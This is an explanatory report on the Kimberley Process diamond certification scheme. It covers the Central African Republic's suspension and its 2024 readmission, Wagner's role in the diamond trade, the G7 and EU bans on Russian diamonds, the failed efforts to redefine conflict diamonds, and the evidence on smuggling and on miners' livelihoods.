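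At the New Delhi Plenary in November 2019, the participants agreed to let the government issue certificates for stones from the eight zones without advance approval. The Monitoring Team would check the records afterwards and match each certificate with a confirmation from the importing country. The change was provisional, and the approval requirement was likely to return within a year if legal exports did not improve.

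The American delegation, which chaired the Monitoring Team, had pushed for this relaxation. As late as 2019, the United States was leading the effort to get more of the country's diamonds into legal trade.

### Wagner and the stalemate

No further zone qualified after 2019. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* and its later report, *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, link this mainly to the arrival of the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, and to Western concern about Russia's growing influence over the country's mines and security forces.

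Touadéra had turned to Russia partly because the UN arms embargo on his country frustrated him, according to International Crisis Group (2024). In early 2021, Russian and Rwandan troops repelled a rebel offensive on Bangui. Wagner then helped the army recapture much of the country, including important mining areas, and established itself within the state. In response, France suspended most of its cooperation, the EU and the World Bank froze budget aid, and the EU suspended its military training mission.

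Wagner also acquired interests in the diamond trade. In 2022 investigators alleged that it secretly controlled Diamville, an export company whose official director they identified as a Wagner executive's driver (OCCRP's *Wagner Mercenaries Profit from Central Africa’s Blood Diamonds*, 2022). GI-TOC found that Wagner seized mines rather than merely guarding them, and obtained permits under opaque conditions.

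Wagner's stones still did not count as conflict diamonds, because Wagner, like the soldiers at Marange, was on the government's side. But in the Central African Republic, Western governments only had to defend an existing restriction, whereas over Zimbabwe they had first needed to win one. The existing restriction predated Wagner's arrival and had no expiry date.

Russia and the United States both supported the ban in 2013 but later disagreed about it. Russia used its term as Chair, which began in 2020, to put fully lifting the ban on the agenda. Lifting it required consensus, so any government that distrusted Russia's motives could keep the ban in place by withholding agreement. Opening new zones required approval from a Monitoring Team that the United States had been chairing, but not a Plenary vote.

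There were other obstacles besides distrust of Russia. The scheme had announced another review mission in 2019, then postponed it because of the security situation, and the offensive of 2020–21 gave inspectors good reason to stay away. The government also seems to have lost interest in the zone system for a time. In May 2024 Jaff Bamenjo of the Civil Society Coalition welcomed its "renewed engagement" with the Monitoring Team, which implies an earlier break. According to IPIS, American and European programmes to improve tracing and mine governance had stalled over Wagner, so the government was getting less help in meeting the tests.

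### The Chair's campaign in 2024

Bin Sulayem became Chair again in 2024 and made ending the country's suspension a priority. In February he visited the country on his own initiative to show that a review mission was feasible. He also headed DMCC, Dubai's free zone for commodity trade, which stood to gain because most of the country's legal diamonds already went to Dubai.

In May the participants held a special plenary in Dubai alongside their Intersessional. There they scheduled the review mission for September (JewelBuzz, 2024), five years after the scheme had first announced one.

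South Africa led the mission, which toured diamond-producing areas from 9 to 15 September. The UN Panel of Experts' *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts pursuant to resolution 2745 (2024)* (2025) lists who took part. Russia sent the largest delegation, with four people, and South Africa sent three. Cameroon sent two, as did the Republic of Congo, which the scheme had removed twenty years earlier. The other five came from industry, civil society and the association of African producers. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Angola were on the team but "unable to join", so no Western government saw the mines on that trip. The Panel's list gives no reason for the absences.

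Feriel Zerouki, the president of the World Diamond Council, told JCK that the mission had found that the country met the minimum requirements. The country's government went into the November Plenary in Dubai asking for all restrictions to be lifted. It had campaigned for months, according to TRT Afrika's *Central Africa Republic wins bid to lift embargo on its diamonds* (2024).

On 15 November 2024 the participants agreed to lift the suspension. A South African delegate blew a vuvuzela and most of the room stood and cheered, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*. The decision reopened every mining area at once. IPIS identified only one condition, that the government report on its progress at the two meetings in 2025. The Kimberley Process's announcement (2024) described the country as "readmitted as a full member", although it had been suspended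 rather than removed.

### Had the country earned it?

The mines minister, Rufin Benam Beltoungou, argued that security had improved and that the country had the systems to trace its diamonds. The UN Panel of Experts supported much of this, finding that armed groups' control of gold and diamond mines had been declining since 2021. In the western prefecture of Nana-Mambéré, for example, anti-balaka leaders still trafficked diamonds but could no longer control the mine sites. Dealers in a Cameroonian border town told the Panel that much less gold and fewer diamonds had reached them over the previous two years. The government had also passed a new mining code in August and revoked or suspended three companies' permits after anti-fraud investigations.

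In October 2024, a month before the decision, the International Crisis Group warned that rebels were still fighting the government in many rural areas, "particularly around gold and diamond mining sites". IPIS reported that armed groups were raiding mines and traders around Bria and Bakouma, that the north-east remained outside government control, and that some rebel factions had been expanding again over the previous two years. IPIS belongs to the Civil Society Coalition and has long criticised the scheme, but its account is compatible with the Panel's on this point, because armed groups could still attack most mines after losing control of them.

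The scheme's four tests are a fairer standard than either side's general claims. Mining officials said the anti-fraud unit had nominally returned to most of the country but couldn't operate in seven artisanal mining areas, including Bria and Ndélé, because of armed groups or continuing military operations. The 2015 framework required a district to have working government control and free movement, and it required the unit's officers to escort the district's diamonds to Bangui. In November 2024 the participants opened Bria along with everywhere else, though it could hardly have qualified as a compliant zone.

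The improvement since 2021 therefore supported adding zones much more strongly than abolishing them. Officials and other sources also told the Panel that smugglers might still be taking as much as 90% of the country's gold and diamonds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its internal controls worked.

### Why the participants agreed

Compliance doesn't explain the timing either. Government forces made their main gains in 2021, when the stalemate was firmest, and according to IPIS some rebels were recovering by 2024. Better security was probably necessary, since inspectors couldn't have travelled without it. But the participants had known for three years that the army held more of the country, and they had added no zones in that time.

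Fatigue played a larger part. Eleven years of suspension had not stopped smuggling or ended the fighting, and hardly anyone still defended it. Zerouki said it "was not helping the situation on the ground". Even the Civil Society Coalition endorsed lifting it, though it presented the decision as proof that the scheme's only tool had failed. The coalition had walked out over Marange in 2011, but this time a government that wanted to block the decision would have had no support from the industry or the NGOs.

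Diplomacy best explains why the suspension ended in 2024, since people had already been tired of it for years. The Chair had made lifting the suspension a personal project, Russia and African participants were pressing for it as a matter of sovereignty, and Western governments had begun to mend their relations with Touadéra. In 2023 France offered to soften its criticism of him if he halted anti-French propaganda. It then resumed budget aid and supported ending the UN arms embargo. The Security Council lifted that embargo unanimously on 30 July 2024, according to What's In Blue's *Central African Republic* (2025), while keeping sanctions on the armed groups. Blocking diamond exports four months later would have been awkward for France, Britain or the United States, and would have given Russia an easy argument in a country where they were trying to regain influence.

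IPIS similarly concluded that political pressure largely drove the decision. It reported that participants in the Dubai debate paid little attention to UN and NGO findings about security at the mines. In the same week the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets standards for openness about mining revenues, suspended the country for breaching its rules.

The participants agreed to the Central African Republic's return even though relations among them had not generally improved. The UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) criticised Russia for blocking discussion of its war in Ukraine at the same Plenary. The British government still welcomed the country's return, while urging it to meet its obligations. According to JCK, the US State Department also supported the decision but asked everyone to exercise "enhanced vigilance". Both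 governments could have objected because of their doubts, but chose to express them in press releases instead.

Now that the zones are gone, exports again continue unless participants agree by consensus to suspend them. Neither the Monitoring Team nor the Follow-Up Committee can still close a district alone, as each could under the old framework. IPIS thinks the 2013 suspension was very likely the scheme's last such ban, because participants who could not recognise conflict diamonds in the Central African Republic are unlikely to find them elsewhere. In 2025 the country's government reportedly proposed letting the scheme suspend countries that promoted "competing certification systems" (Jeweller's *Diamond sanctions*), a proposal aimed at the G7's controls on Russian diamonds.

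## Disputes over Russian diamonds and import bans outside the scheme

The Kimberley Process requires participants to refuse uncertified rough diamonds, but not to accept every certified one. A government that can't get consensus for a suspension can still ban imports of a country's diamonds if it can find a basis in its own law and a trade-law defence other than the WTO waiver. The United States and the European Union restricted trade in Zimbabwe's diamonds this way. The G7 group of large industrial democracies did the same to Russia, one of the world's biggest producers, after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

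### Measures against Marange diamonds

In July 2008, three months before the army took over Marange, the U.S. Treasury froze the assets of Zimbabwe's state mining company and barred Americans from dealing with it. It acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. In December 2011, a month after the United States had accepted the Kinshasa settlement, the Treasury also listed Mbada and Marange Resources by name. An American dealer who bought their stones could break the law even if the parcel had a valid Kimberley certificate.

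The EU also froze the state company's assets, but lifted the freeze in September 2013, after an election in Zimbabwe. Dealers in Antwerp could then buy from the company again. The American sanctions lasted until March 2024, when President Biden ended the whole Zimbabwe programme.

A narrower American measure appears to still be in force. On 1 October 2019, U.S. Customs and Border Protection ordered its officers to detain rough diamonds from Marange because it had information indicating forced labour there. The agency acted under section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which bans imports of goods made wholly or partly with forced labour. An importer whose diamonds are detained can try to prove that they were produced without forced labour, or ship them to another country. The order has no expiry date, so it stays in place until the agency changes or revokes it.

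The Tariff Act's forced-labour rule applies whether rebels or soldiers impose the labour, so it avoids the argument that had held up the Kimberley Process for two years. But the American order covers only rough diamonds, and most of the world's diamonds are cut in India, where the order doesn't apply.

### Why the scheme did not act on Russia

Russia was a far bigger problem for the scheme than Zimbabwe. Its partly state-owned mining company, Alrosa, produced about 30% of the world's rough diamonds in 2021. BusinessLIVE's *Russia blocks effort to redefine ‘conflict diamonds’ at Botswana meeting* (2022), a Reuters report based on participants' letters, describes a dispute over the agenda for the June 2022 Intersessional. Ukraine, the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States wanted to discuss Russia's invasion of Ukraine and whether to widen the definition of conflict diamonds.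 A draft agenda set aside an hour for this, but the item was dropped after Russia, Belarus, the Central African Republic, Kyrgyzstan and Mali objected.

Russia's delegate wrote that events in Ukraine had "no implications" for the scheme and were "absolutely beyond the scope" of certification. The other four called the proposal political or outside the scheme's remit. All four had backed Russia in recent votes at the UN General Assembly. The Central African Republic had another reason to support Russia, which was working to get the republic's export restrictions lifted.

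Russia had a good case under the written definition of conflict diamonds, because Alrosa's revenue was going to a government, not to rebels. The minimum requirements had been enough to remove the Republic of Congo, but they were hard to use against Russia because the complaint was about how it spent the money, not whether it could trace its stones. These are reasons to reject a finding against Russia, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse an hour's discussion, especially one about whether the definition should change. Canada's delegate, Ioanna Sahas Martin, argued that a scheme that certifies diamonds as conflict-free can't refuse to consider whether they are funding an invasion.

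Ukraine then proposed two amendments. One would have extended the definition of conflict diamonds to cover government actors, and the other would have let participants vote by majority to expel a country that violated another participant's sovereignty. Russia could have blocked both. Britain, the EU and the United States also asked Russia to step down from the committees it chaired.

Three years later, Ukraine's supporters had made little progress. After the November 2025 Plenary, the European Union complained that the scheme had again been "prevented from discussing" how Russian diamonds were funding the war.

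### How the G7 and EU bans work

The United States banned imports of Russian diamonds in March 2022, and both it and Britain imposed sanctions on Alrosa. The American ban had a large gap at first because customs rules generally treat a diamond as a product of the country where it was cut. A Russian stone polished in India could therefore enter the United States as an Indian one. In December 2023 the G7 leaders agreed to restrict imports of diamonds mined in Russia, wherever they were cut.

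The EU put its part of the agreement into Article 3p of its main sanctions regulation on Russia, and the European Commission's *Restrictions on diamonds* (2025) sets out the stages. From 1 January 2024 the EU banned diamonds that came from Russia or had passed through it. On 1 March it extended the ban to Russian stones of at least one carat that had been processed in another country, and on 1 September it lowered that threshold to half a carat. Stones that had left Russia before the relevant date are exempt.

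For rough diamonds, the EU added its own checks to the Kimberley certificate. Since 1 March 2025 it has refused mixed parcels of larger stones, other than exempt older stock, unless the certificate lists every country where the stones were mined. The Diamond Office in Antwerp examines the stones and supporting documents, records the parcel in a registry and issues a G7 certificate, whose 35-digit number the importer puts on the customs declaration. Other G7 members accept that certificate as evidence that the stones aren't Russian, though they can ask for more evidence.

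Through its own import rules, the EU has obtained information that the scheme has never required on every certificate. The physical check adds less than it might seem to, because officials can weigh and count stones far more reliably than they can tell where the stones were mined.

Polished diamonds are harder to check because they have no Kimberley certificate and a polisher may buy rough from many countries. The EU planned to require full traceability for them but postponed this more than once. Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* quotes the Council's explanation in February 2025 that "governance issues" still needed cooperation with the G7 and other countries. In December the Commission conceded that governments' evidence requirements still didn't match and said it would keep accepting ordinary documents.

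In April 2026 the EU settled on requiring a signed statement from importers of polished diamonds. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), they must confirm that the stones were not mined, processed or produced in Russia. National authorities can ask for supporting evidence, such as invoices or laboratory reports. This is a much weaker check than tracing each stone from the mine, and its effectiveness depends heavily on how often authorities ask for that evidence.

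The size threshold leaves another gap, because the EU applies it to the stone's weight on arrival. A 0.9-carat Russian rough diamond can't enter, but it can once someone in India has polished it down to 0.4 carats. The EU has also postponed its ban on jewellery made in third countries with Russian diamonds, without setting a new date. Jewellery coming directly from Russia remains banned.

The American ban also remains in place, and covers stones of half a carat or more that were mined or polished in Russia. On 26 August 2026 the Treasury renewed a licence for Russian stones that had left the country before the 2024 cut-off dates, extending it to 1 September 2027, according to IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027*. The licence is a concession to dealers with old stock, but extending it also gives anyone with newer stones more time to pass them off as old ones.

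Traders may also have routed Russian diamonds through neighbouring countries. BM.GE's *EU delays ban on import of Russian jewelry* (2024) pointed to Armenia, which exported $589 million of diamonds in 2023 amid reports that it was re-exporting Russian precious stones. The total doesn't show how many of those diamonds were Russian or where they went.

### A proposal to suspend the G7's members

In 2025 the Central African Republic, whose own suspension had recently ended, asked the Chair to act against countries that ran a second certification system. Its mines minister, Rufin Benam Beltoungou, wanted an administrative decision requiring participants to "refrain from promoting, supporting, or implementing competing certification systems", and he named the G7's system in his letter. A country that ignored the rule would first have to send the Chair a formal explanation. If it persisted despite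 warnings, the Chair would consider suspending it.

JCK's sources thought the proposal had almost no chance, because the G7 members would almost certainly block a rule aimed at them. Even a government that disliked the G7 system might have hesitated to support it, since suspending the United States and the EU would cut African exporters off from some of their most important legal markets.

The charge that the EU's checks compete with the Kimberley Process is also only partly fair. The EU still requires a Kimberley certificate for every shipment of rough diamonds and describes its own checks as complementary. But a valid certificate is no longer enough to get a Russian stone into Antwerp.

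Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the proposal's sponsors must have known it would fail, and that it made more sense as geopolitics than as diamond policy. Russia's allies would block the discussion of Russian diamonds that Ukraine wanted, and the G7 would block this proposal from the other camp. He expected this to produce more accusations and take time away from reform.

### Three attempts to change the definition

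Participants were arguing about state violence well before Russia invaded Ukraine. At the New Delhi Plenary in November 2019, they ended a three-year review without agreeing on a broader scope for the scheme, as Engineering News' *KP plenary fails to reach consensus on strengthened scope* reported. African governments mainly worried about their sovereignty and about bringing political conflicts into the scheme. The industry's World Diamond Council had already expanded its own warranty system, so that sellers who put the warranty on their invoices also committed to guidelines that refer to conventions on human rights, labour and corruption. The Plenary endorsed that system, so governments accepted standards for companies that they wouldn't write into their own definition of conflict diamonds.

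The war in Ukraine complicated the second attempt, in 2022, to revise the definition of conflict diamonds. Ukraine wanted the definition to cover government actors, which would have included the Russian state. At the November Plenary in Gaborone, the World Diamond Council's president, Edward Asscher, told delegates that failure was "not an option", but they did not reach agreement and the question went into another three-year review.

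In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association proposed a new text, and some participants announced a breakthrough. Civil society groups disagreed. They said in Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the “Breakthrough”* that the divisions were as deep as before and that the main achievement was keeping people talking.

The version that reached the Dubai Plenary that November went well beyond rebels. According to Parker (2025), in *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, it covered violence by militias, mercenaries, organised criminals, private military and security companies, and "other non-State actors". It added "systematic or widespread violence" to armed conflict, and explicitly brought diamond-mining communities under the scheme's protection. (Jewellery Monthly reported before the vote that the draft also covered violence by "State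 or private actors", but this conflicts with the later accounts and would have left the Western governments with little to object to.)

The EU, Canada, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected the text because it did not cover state actors. The EU wanted the label to apply to diamonds associated with "armed conflict or systematic or widespread violence by State actors". The African producers replied that their text was "carefully drafted" to avoid language that would affect participants' sovereignty. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) counted 32 objectors by counting the 27 EU members separately, but the EU is a single participant, so there were six. The Chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem, said that 30 countries had endorsed the change, including every African country present. The United States did not attend in person or online.

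In a speech quoted in Rapaport's *Kimberley Process Fails to Expand Conflict-Diamond Definition*, Bin Sulayem accused "a handful of states" of bringing a geopolitical matter into the scheme. Those states probably did have Russia in mind. In JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025), Merket said that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free. But human rights groups had been demanding that the definition include governments since before the war in Ukraine, when soldiers killed miners at Marange, and the Civil Society Coalition still supported this demand in 2025.

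The six were not the only ones using a veto. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) says in its closing remarks that vetoes "came from all sides". African governments, Russia and its allies would have blocked the Western wording just as the Western governments blocked theirs. The six were more visible because the text under negotiation was the African one.

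By holding out, the Western governments gave up a definition that would have covered violence by private military companies. Under the African text, diamonds linked to the Wagner Group's abuses in the Central African Republic might have counted as conflict diamonds for the first time. The text wouldn't have covered violence by the Zimbabwean army at Marange or the Russian army in Ukraine. A government that cared mainly about miners in Africa had good reason to accept it and keep arguing about the rest. But the EU was sanctioning Russia, and would have been agreeing to a modern definition written to leave Russia out.

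The practical loss may have been smaller than either camp suggested, because participants would still have had to agree on which diamonds met the new definition. The coalition predicted that someone would veto any finding that diamonds met it. Touadéra's government or Russia, for instance, could have objected to a finding against Wagner.

### New Delhi, 2026

The definition was still unsettled when this year's Plenary opened in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. Feriel Zerouki, then president of the World Diamond Council, had said after Dubai that the subject was unlikely to return before the next review began in 2028. But her successor, Ronnie VanderLinden, told the opening session, "We do not need another review and reform cycle", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. He also asked participants to fund a permanent secretariat and to agree on a final communiqué, which they had failed to do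 the year before.

India, which holds the chair, seemed unlikely to push for more than all participants could accept. Its UN ambassador had said on 18 November that cooperation on natural resources works best when it is "voluntary, consensus-based, and nationally led", according to News India Times' *India champions Diamond Trade and fairer rules at UN*. The Plenary had until 4 December to decide on the definition and had announced no decision by 1 December.

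### Enforcement or a divided system?

One argument for bans outside the scheme is that the G7 governments had no alternative within it. Russia and its allies wouldn't allow a discussion, let alone a suspension, so Russian stones would still be entering G7 markets if those governments had waited for consensus. The bans needed only the agreement of the governments imposing them, and each government can tighten or lift its own measures without the consent of the exporter's allies, as the EU did with Zimbabwe's state mining company.

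But a ban by some buyers is weaker than an exclusion by all of them. The Commission says that a diamond ban is "only effective if a major part of the world's diamond retail market" takes part. The G7 has much of that market, which gives it influence over polished stones, but it has little of the cutting industry. IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026) reports that India cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds. India hasn't banned Russian rough diamonds, so Alrosa can legally sell to Indian factories, which can send the polished stones to buyers outside the G7, or the smaller ones to Europe.

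The African producers object that they bear the burden of somebody else's war. They have to prove that their diamonds aren't Russian, and at the end of 2025 the EU listed only one office, in Antwerp, that could verify rough stones. In early 2024 the leaders of Angola, Botswana and Namibia wrote to the G7 to protest against the plan. India's ambassador similarly warned that supply-chain rules in general could become "disguised barriers to trade for developing countries".

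The complaint about Antwerp is weaker for stones sold into Europe, because 99.99% of the EU's rough imports went through Belgium anyway. The paperwork is a better reason to object. A large mining company can document thousands of carats from one pit, while a dealer who buys a few stones each from dozens of diggers has to do much the same work for a far smaller sale. A dealer who can't do it may have to sell to someone outside the G7 at a lower price, despite having done nothing wrong and having had no say in the rule.

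Higher prices could offset some of the cost to African producers. Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, suggested that the restrictions might make diamonds more expensive in G7 countries than elsewhere, according to Butyrina (2026), in *Минфин*. He has an obvious interest in saying that sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. But if he is right, African producers who can prove where their stones come from would benefit from the higher prices, while diggers without papers would mostly miss out.

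Europe's dealers may be losing business too. The value of the EU's rough diamond exports fell by more than $1 billion, or 26%, in 2025, according to Kimberley Process data in RIA Novosti's *Стоимость экспорта алмазов странами ЕС снизилась на 26 процентов* (2026). The diamond market was weak everywhere that year, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from the ban.

Critics are partly right that the bans divide the system. Russian diamonds with a Kimberley certificate could once enter every participant's market, but now they can enter only some. The African association accuses Western governments of bypassing the scheme with their sanctions, and this resentment has made other agreements harder to reach. But the bans followed the deadlock over Russia, and some of the scheme's recent disputes had little to do with the bans or that deadlock. Israel blocked Qatar's bid to chair the scheme in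 2026, and South Africa objected to a third year under the United Arab Emirates because it wanted the chair to rotate.

The EU could meet part of the African complaint without weakening its ban by recognising verification offices in producing countries and helping to pay for the records that small dealers need. Neither step would require the consent of Russia or any other participant in the Kimberley Process.

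## What trade data and field studies show about exclusion

When the Kimberley Process excludes a country, the government loses its legal exports and the tax on them, but the diamonds may still reach buyers. If smugglers take every stone that dealers used to export with certificates, exclusion punishes the state without shrinking the trade. Official exports fall after any effective exclusion, so the fall doesn't show that fewer diamonds reached buyers. To find that out, analysts have to estimate leakage (the trade that continues despite exclusion) without records from smugglers.

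### How analysts detect leakage

The cheapest method compares a country's recorded exports with its partners' recorded imports. A shipment that appears only in the importer's records may well have left the exporting country illegally. This method works only if someone declares the goods honestly at one end. If a dealer carries diamonds across a river and declares a false origin on the other side, the smuggling doesn't show up in these figures. Dealers can also make the trade look larger than it was by overstating a parcel's value.

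Analysts can also roughly estimate smuggling by subtracting a country's legal exports from what its deposits could yield, but estimates of that yield vary widely. For the Central African Republic, the US Geological Survey's *The Central African Republic Diamond Database* gives reported production of 300,000 to 470,000 carats a year, while Engineering News' *Diamonds bring new life to war-torn Central African Republic* put annual capacity at 840,000 carats. The country legally exported 118,044 carats in 2022, so the resulting estimates of smuggling range from about 180,000 to 720,000 carats.

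Neither reported production nor production capacity measures how many diamonds were mined, because reports omit stones that miners hid from officials and capacity includes stones that nobody dug up. Satellite images show where the pits are but not how many diamonds they contain. According to Beevor, Central African miners may dig for months and find nothing.

Experts can also compare stones with the "footprint" of a country's mines. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic* (2014) describes a case from May 2014, when Belgian officials seized parcels in Antwerp that had come from Dubai with Kimberley certificates. The parcels were addressed to Kardiam, the Belgian branch of the Central African buying house Badica. Kimberley Process diamond experts looked at photographs and thought it highly probable that the stones were Central African. Some resembled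 stones from Nola, in the west, and others those from Bria and Sam-Ouandja, in the rebel-held east.

The photographs couldn't show who had supplied the false papers. Officials in the United Arab Emirates traced the exporters' parcels to 18 earlier imports, eight of them from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congolese officials accepted that Central African stones might have entered their legal supply. But they suggested that traders could also have smuggled the stones directly into the Emirates and swapped them for lower-quality ones in a Congolese parcel, so the carat totals still matched. Kardiam denied any part in smuggling.

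This method works less well once smugglers know what the experts expect, and some people suspected that smugglers were assembling parcels to match the footprint. A civil society expert who had worked on the scheme's Monitoring Team also told Beevor that photographs of legal Central African exports were often too poor to assess and arrived months late.

### Congolese diamonds in Lebanon

Import records showed trade in the Republic of Congo's diamonds after its exclusion. Global Witness (2005) searched Lebanon's public customs data and found recorded imports of $90 million of Congolese rough diamonds in February 2005 and another $66 million in March. Congo had by then been out of the scheme for seven months. Lebanon was also outside the scheme, so the trade broke no Kimberley rule.

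The figures look odd, though, because both are round numbers and together they are nearly three times the total exports Congo had declared in fourteen months as a participant. A Lebanese official confirmed that diamonds had come from Congo, but said that their declared value was artificially high and that an investigation was under way. The records are decent evidence that Congo still had a buyer, but they don't reliably show how much that buyer paid.

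Congo had also sent Lebanon $15 million of diamonds in May 2004, a month after Lebanon lost its place in the scheme. Congo was still a participant, so this earlier shipment did break the rules. When Lebanon rejoined in September 2005, it had to start refusing Congolese stones, which closed this outlet, at least officially.

### Missing exports from Venezuela and Marange

Venezuela's official returns are hard to reconcile with its vice minister's claim in June 2007 that diamond production had stopped more than a year earlier. The returns now published by the Kimberley Process show production of 27,598 carats in 2006 and 14,503 in 2007. From 2006 to 2010 they total about 61,000 carats mined and none exported. Unless buyers kept all of those stones in Venezuela, some left without certificates.

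The same returns then show no production until 2020, fewer than 3,000 carats in total from 2020 to 2022, and none from 2023 to 2025. They show no exports in any year since 2005, including the nine full years after Venezuela's readmission. They also contain at least one obvious error, since the value of production is identical to the cent in 2005 and 2006, although the weight fell by half.

The zeros probably reflect Venezuela's record-keeping more than its mines' output. Partnership Africa Canada's estimate of 150,000 carats a year dates from 2006, before the self-suspension, so it can't show whether smuggling rose or fell afterwards. Exports had also stopped before the self-suspension, so there is no drop in legal trade to measure.

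The effect of the restrictions on Marange is hard to measure for a different reason. Zimbabwe sold only a fraction of the field's 2010 output at that year's two supervised auctions, but the mining companies were also stockpiling diamonds legally, so the difference between output and auction sales isn't an estimate of smuggling.

The first auction brought in about $51 a carat. An analyst can't tell from this average how much of a discount buyers demanded, because the price of rough diamonds depends heavily on size and quality. Estimating the discount would require the price of similar stones from an unrestricted mine. Rapaport's boycott may also have reduced the bidding.

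### What the Central African government lost

The evidence is much better for the Central African Republic, where UN investigators began work in 2014. In 2012, the last full year before its suspension, the country legally exported about 371,000 carats of diamonds worth $62.1 million, according to Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels*. Diamonds made up about half of the country's total exports by that account, and 40% by other estimates.

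Most of the $62.1 million went to miners and traders, and the treasury received only the taxes, though Africa Confidential also equates the full sum with 20% of the government's budget receipts. The news agency IPS gives the tax on diamonds as 12%. If that rate applied to the full sum, the state collected about $7.5 million. Losing that revenue would still have been painful for a government that had just lost control of much of its territory, and the mines minister, Joseph Agbo, complained that the ban was "adding misery to misery".

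Legal exports stopped in May 2013. They resumed in 2016 with 10,653 carats and had grown to 118,044 carats by 2022, according to Beevor, who describes the remaining gap as a loss of almost two-thirds of state diamond revenue. The two-thirds fall is in carats, though, and the loss of revenue also depends on prices and tax rates. Six years after the scheme began readmitting its diamonds, the government was still collecting tax on far fewer carats than before the suspension.

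### How much smugglers took over

The UN Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic estimated in October 2014 that the suspension had added 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, to existing smuggling. The Panel started from the fairly low legal exports of early 2013. It allowed for a slowdown in mining, which officials put at 35–40%, and for the stones that the buying houses Sodiam and Badica had purchased and stored in Bangui. It treated the rest as smuggled. The weakness of this method is that it also counts stones that traders hid until the ban ended.

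The Kimberley Process knew by June 2014 that Central African diamonds were still turning up in shipments, and it asked its working groups to estimate how much the country was mining and how much might have left since the suspension. Officials were intercepting very little of what was smuggled out. Antwerp seized 6,634 carats in parcels of mixed origin, less than 5% of the Panel's estimate. In Cameroon, the main smuggling route, the authorities confiscated 23.78 carats that June, which someone had presented for certification without papers.

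The suspension's effect depends on how much smuggling there was before it, and estimates of that differ greatly. A civil society expert told Beevor that smugglers took only 10–20% of the country's diamonds before 2013, and some experts thought it was less than 10%. IPS, citing IPIS, put the share at about 30% and blamed the 12% tax, which was 3.25% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Worldcrunch's *How diamond smuggling drives Central African religious war* claimed that most of the stones were already leaving illegally in 2012.

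Estimates of smuggling after the suspension vary less than those for the period before it. In June 2014 the former mines minister Olivier Malibangar said 80% of production was leaving the country illegally. A former member of the UN Panel told Beevor that most illicit sellers would take 10–20% of their stones to the official office in Bangui and sell the rest over the border. If the lower estimates of earlier smuggling are right, the legal and illegal shares had roughly reversed. If Worldcrunch is right, smuggling was already widespread and the suspension made it somewhat worse.

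Smuggling also continued after the partial reopening. Beevor cites estimates that smugglers took $183–240 million of diamonds out of the country from 2016 to 2020. That is $37–48 million a year, or three-fifths to three-quarters of its legal diamond exports in 2012.

Most of these stones went through Cameroon. *From Conflict to Illicit*, a Partnership Africa Canada report that draws on interviews there in 2016, calls it "undoubtedly the main transit country". It is less clear that many of the stones got Cameroonian certificates. By mid-August 2014 the buying house Gems Africa, whose agent was buying stones from across the border, had officially exported only 815 carats. According to Beevor, smugglers more commonly took the stones on to Dubai, where traders could slip them into mixed parcels, or to India for cutting. Careful checks in Cameroon's certification office would therefore have missed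 most of the trade.

### What happened to the miners

Digging for river diamonds takes money up front, because miners need food and tools through weeks when they may find nothing. In the Central African Republic, the money usually came from a trader who later bought the stones. Beevor interviewed 14 people remotely, including former UN investigators, mining experts and industry representatives, and describes how this arrangement broke down after 2013. Militia violence drove many Muslim traders into Cameroon. The Kimberley Process suspension then cut the legal demand that the remaining financiers depended on.

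Smugglers replaced the buyers who had financed the miners' digging. They could offer a better price for each stone because they hadn't paid for the digging, and some miners concluded that their former buyers had been fixing prices. But smugglers rarely financed new pits, so investment in mining fell.

IPIS found that miners were getting less for their stones because both legal and illegal traders discounted Central African diamonds for reputational risk. These accounts are compatible if smugglers outbid the old financiers while everyone was paying less than before. A miner might then get a larger share of a lower price and still be worse off over a season because nobody was paying for his food.

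The IPIS report of 2025 drew on interviews with miners, traders, officials, civil society groups and international experts, and concluded that the embargo often harmed miners more than it harmed armed groups. Such interviews are useful for explaining how the harm came about, but they can't easily separate the effects of the embargo from those of the war, which was also scaring off buyers.

Diamonds dominated mining in the Central African Republic before 2013, but many miners later moved into gold. For IPIS's *Mapping artisanal mining sites in the Western Central African Republic (2019)* (2019), teams working with the national authorities visited 322 sites in seven western prefectures from April to July 2019. People were mining only gold at 201 sites, only diamonds at 61, and both at 60. IPIS estimated the workforce in the survey at 62,042 people, 28% of them women.

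The embargo was probably one reason for the shift to gold, but a single survey has no earlier count to compare with. Gold is also easier to sell, because a local shopkeeper can buy a gram or two, while nobody in the bush has the cash for a large diamond. The timing also suggests other causes, since IPIS dates the growing move into gold from 2016, three years after the suspension and the year legal exports resumed. The UN sanctioned Badica, one of the country's best-connected buying houses, from August 2015 until 2021 for dealing in stones from rebel areas. Losing Badica's money may have caused some of the damage to miners that people blame on the Kimberley Process.

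### How armed groups made their money

The suspension didn't stop rebels from earning money from diamonds. The UN Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic reported that former Seleka fighters in Sam-Ouandja charged each aircraft $100 to land and took daily payments from dealers for guarding their premises. Satellite images showed mining there increasing rapidly in 2014, a year into the ban. In the west, anti-balaka members mined or traded diamonds, and the main dealers in Berberati admitted that they couldn't rule out that their purchases benefited armed groups.

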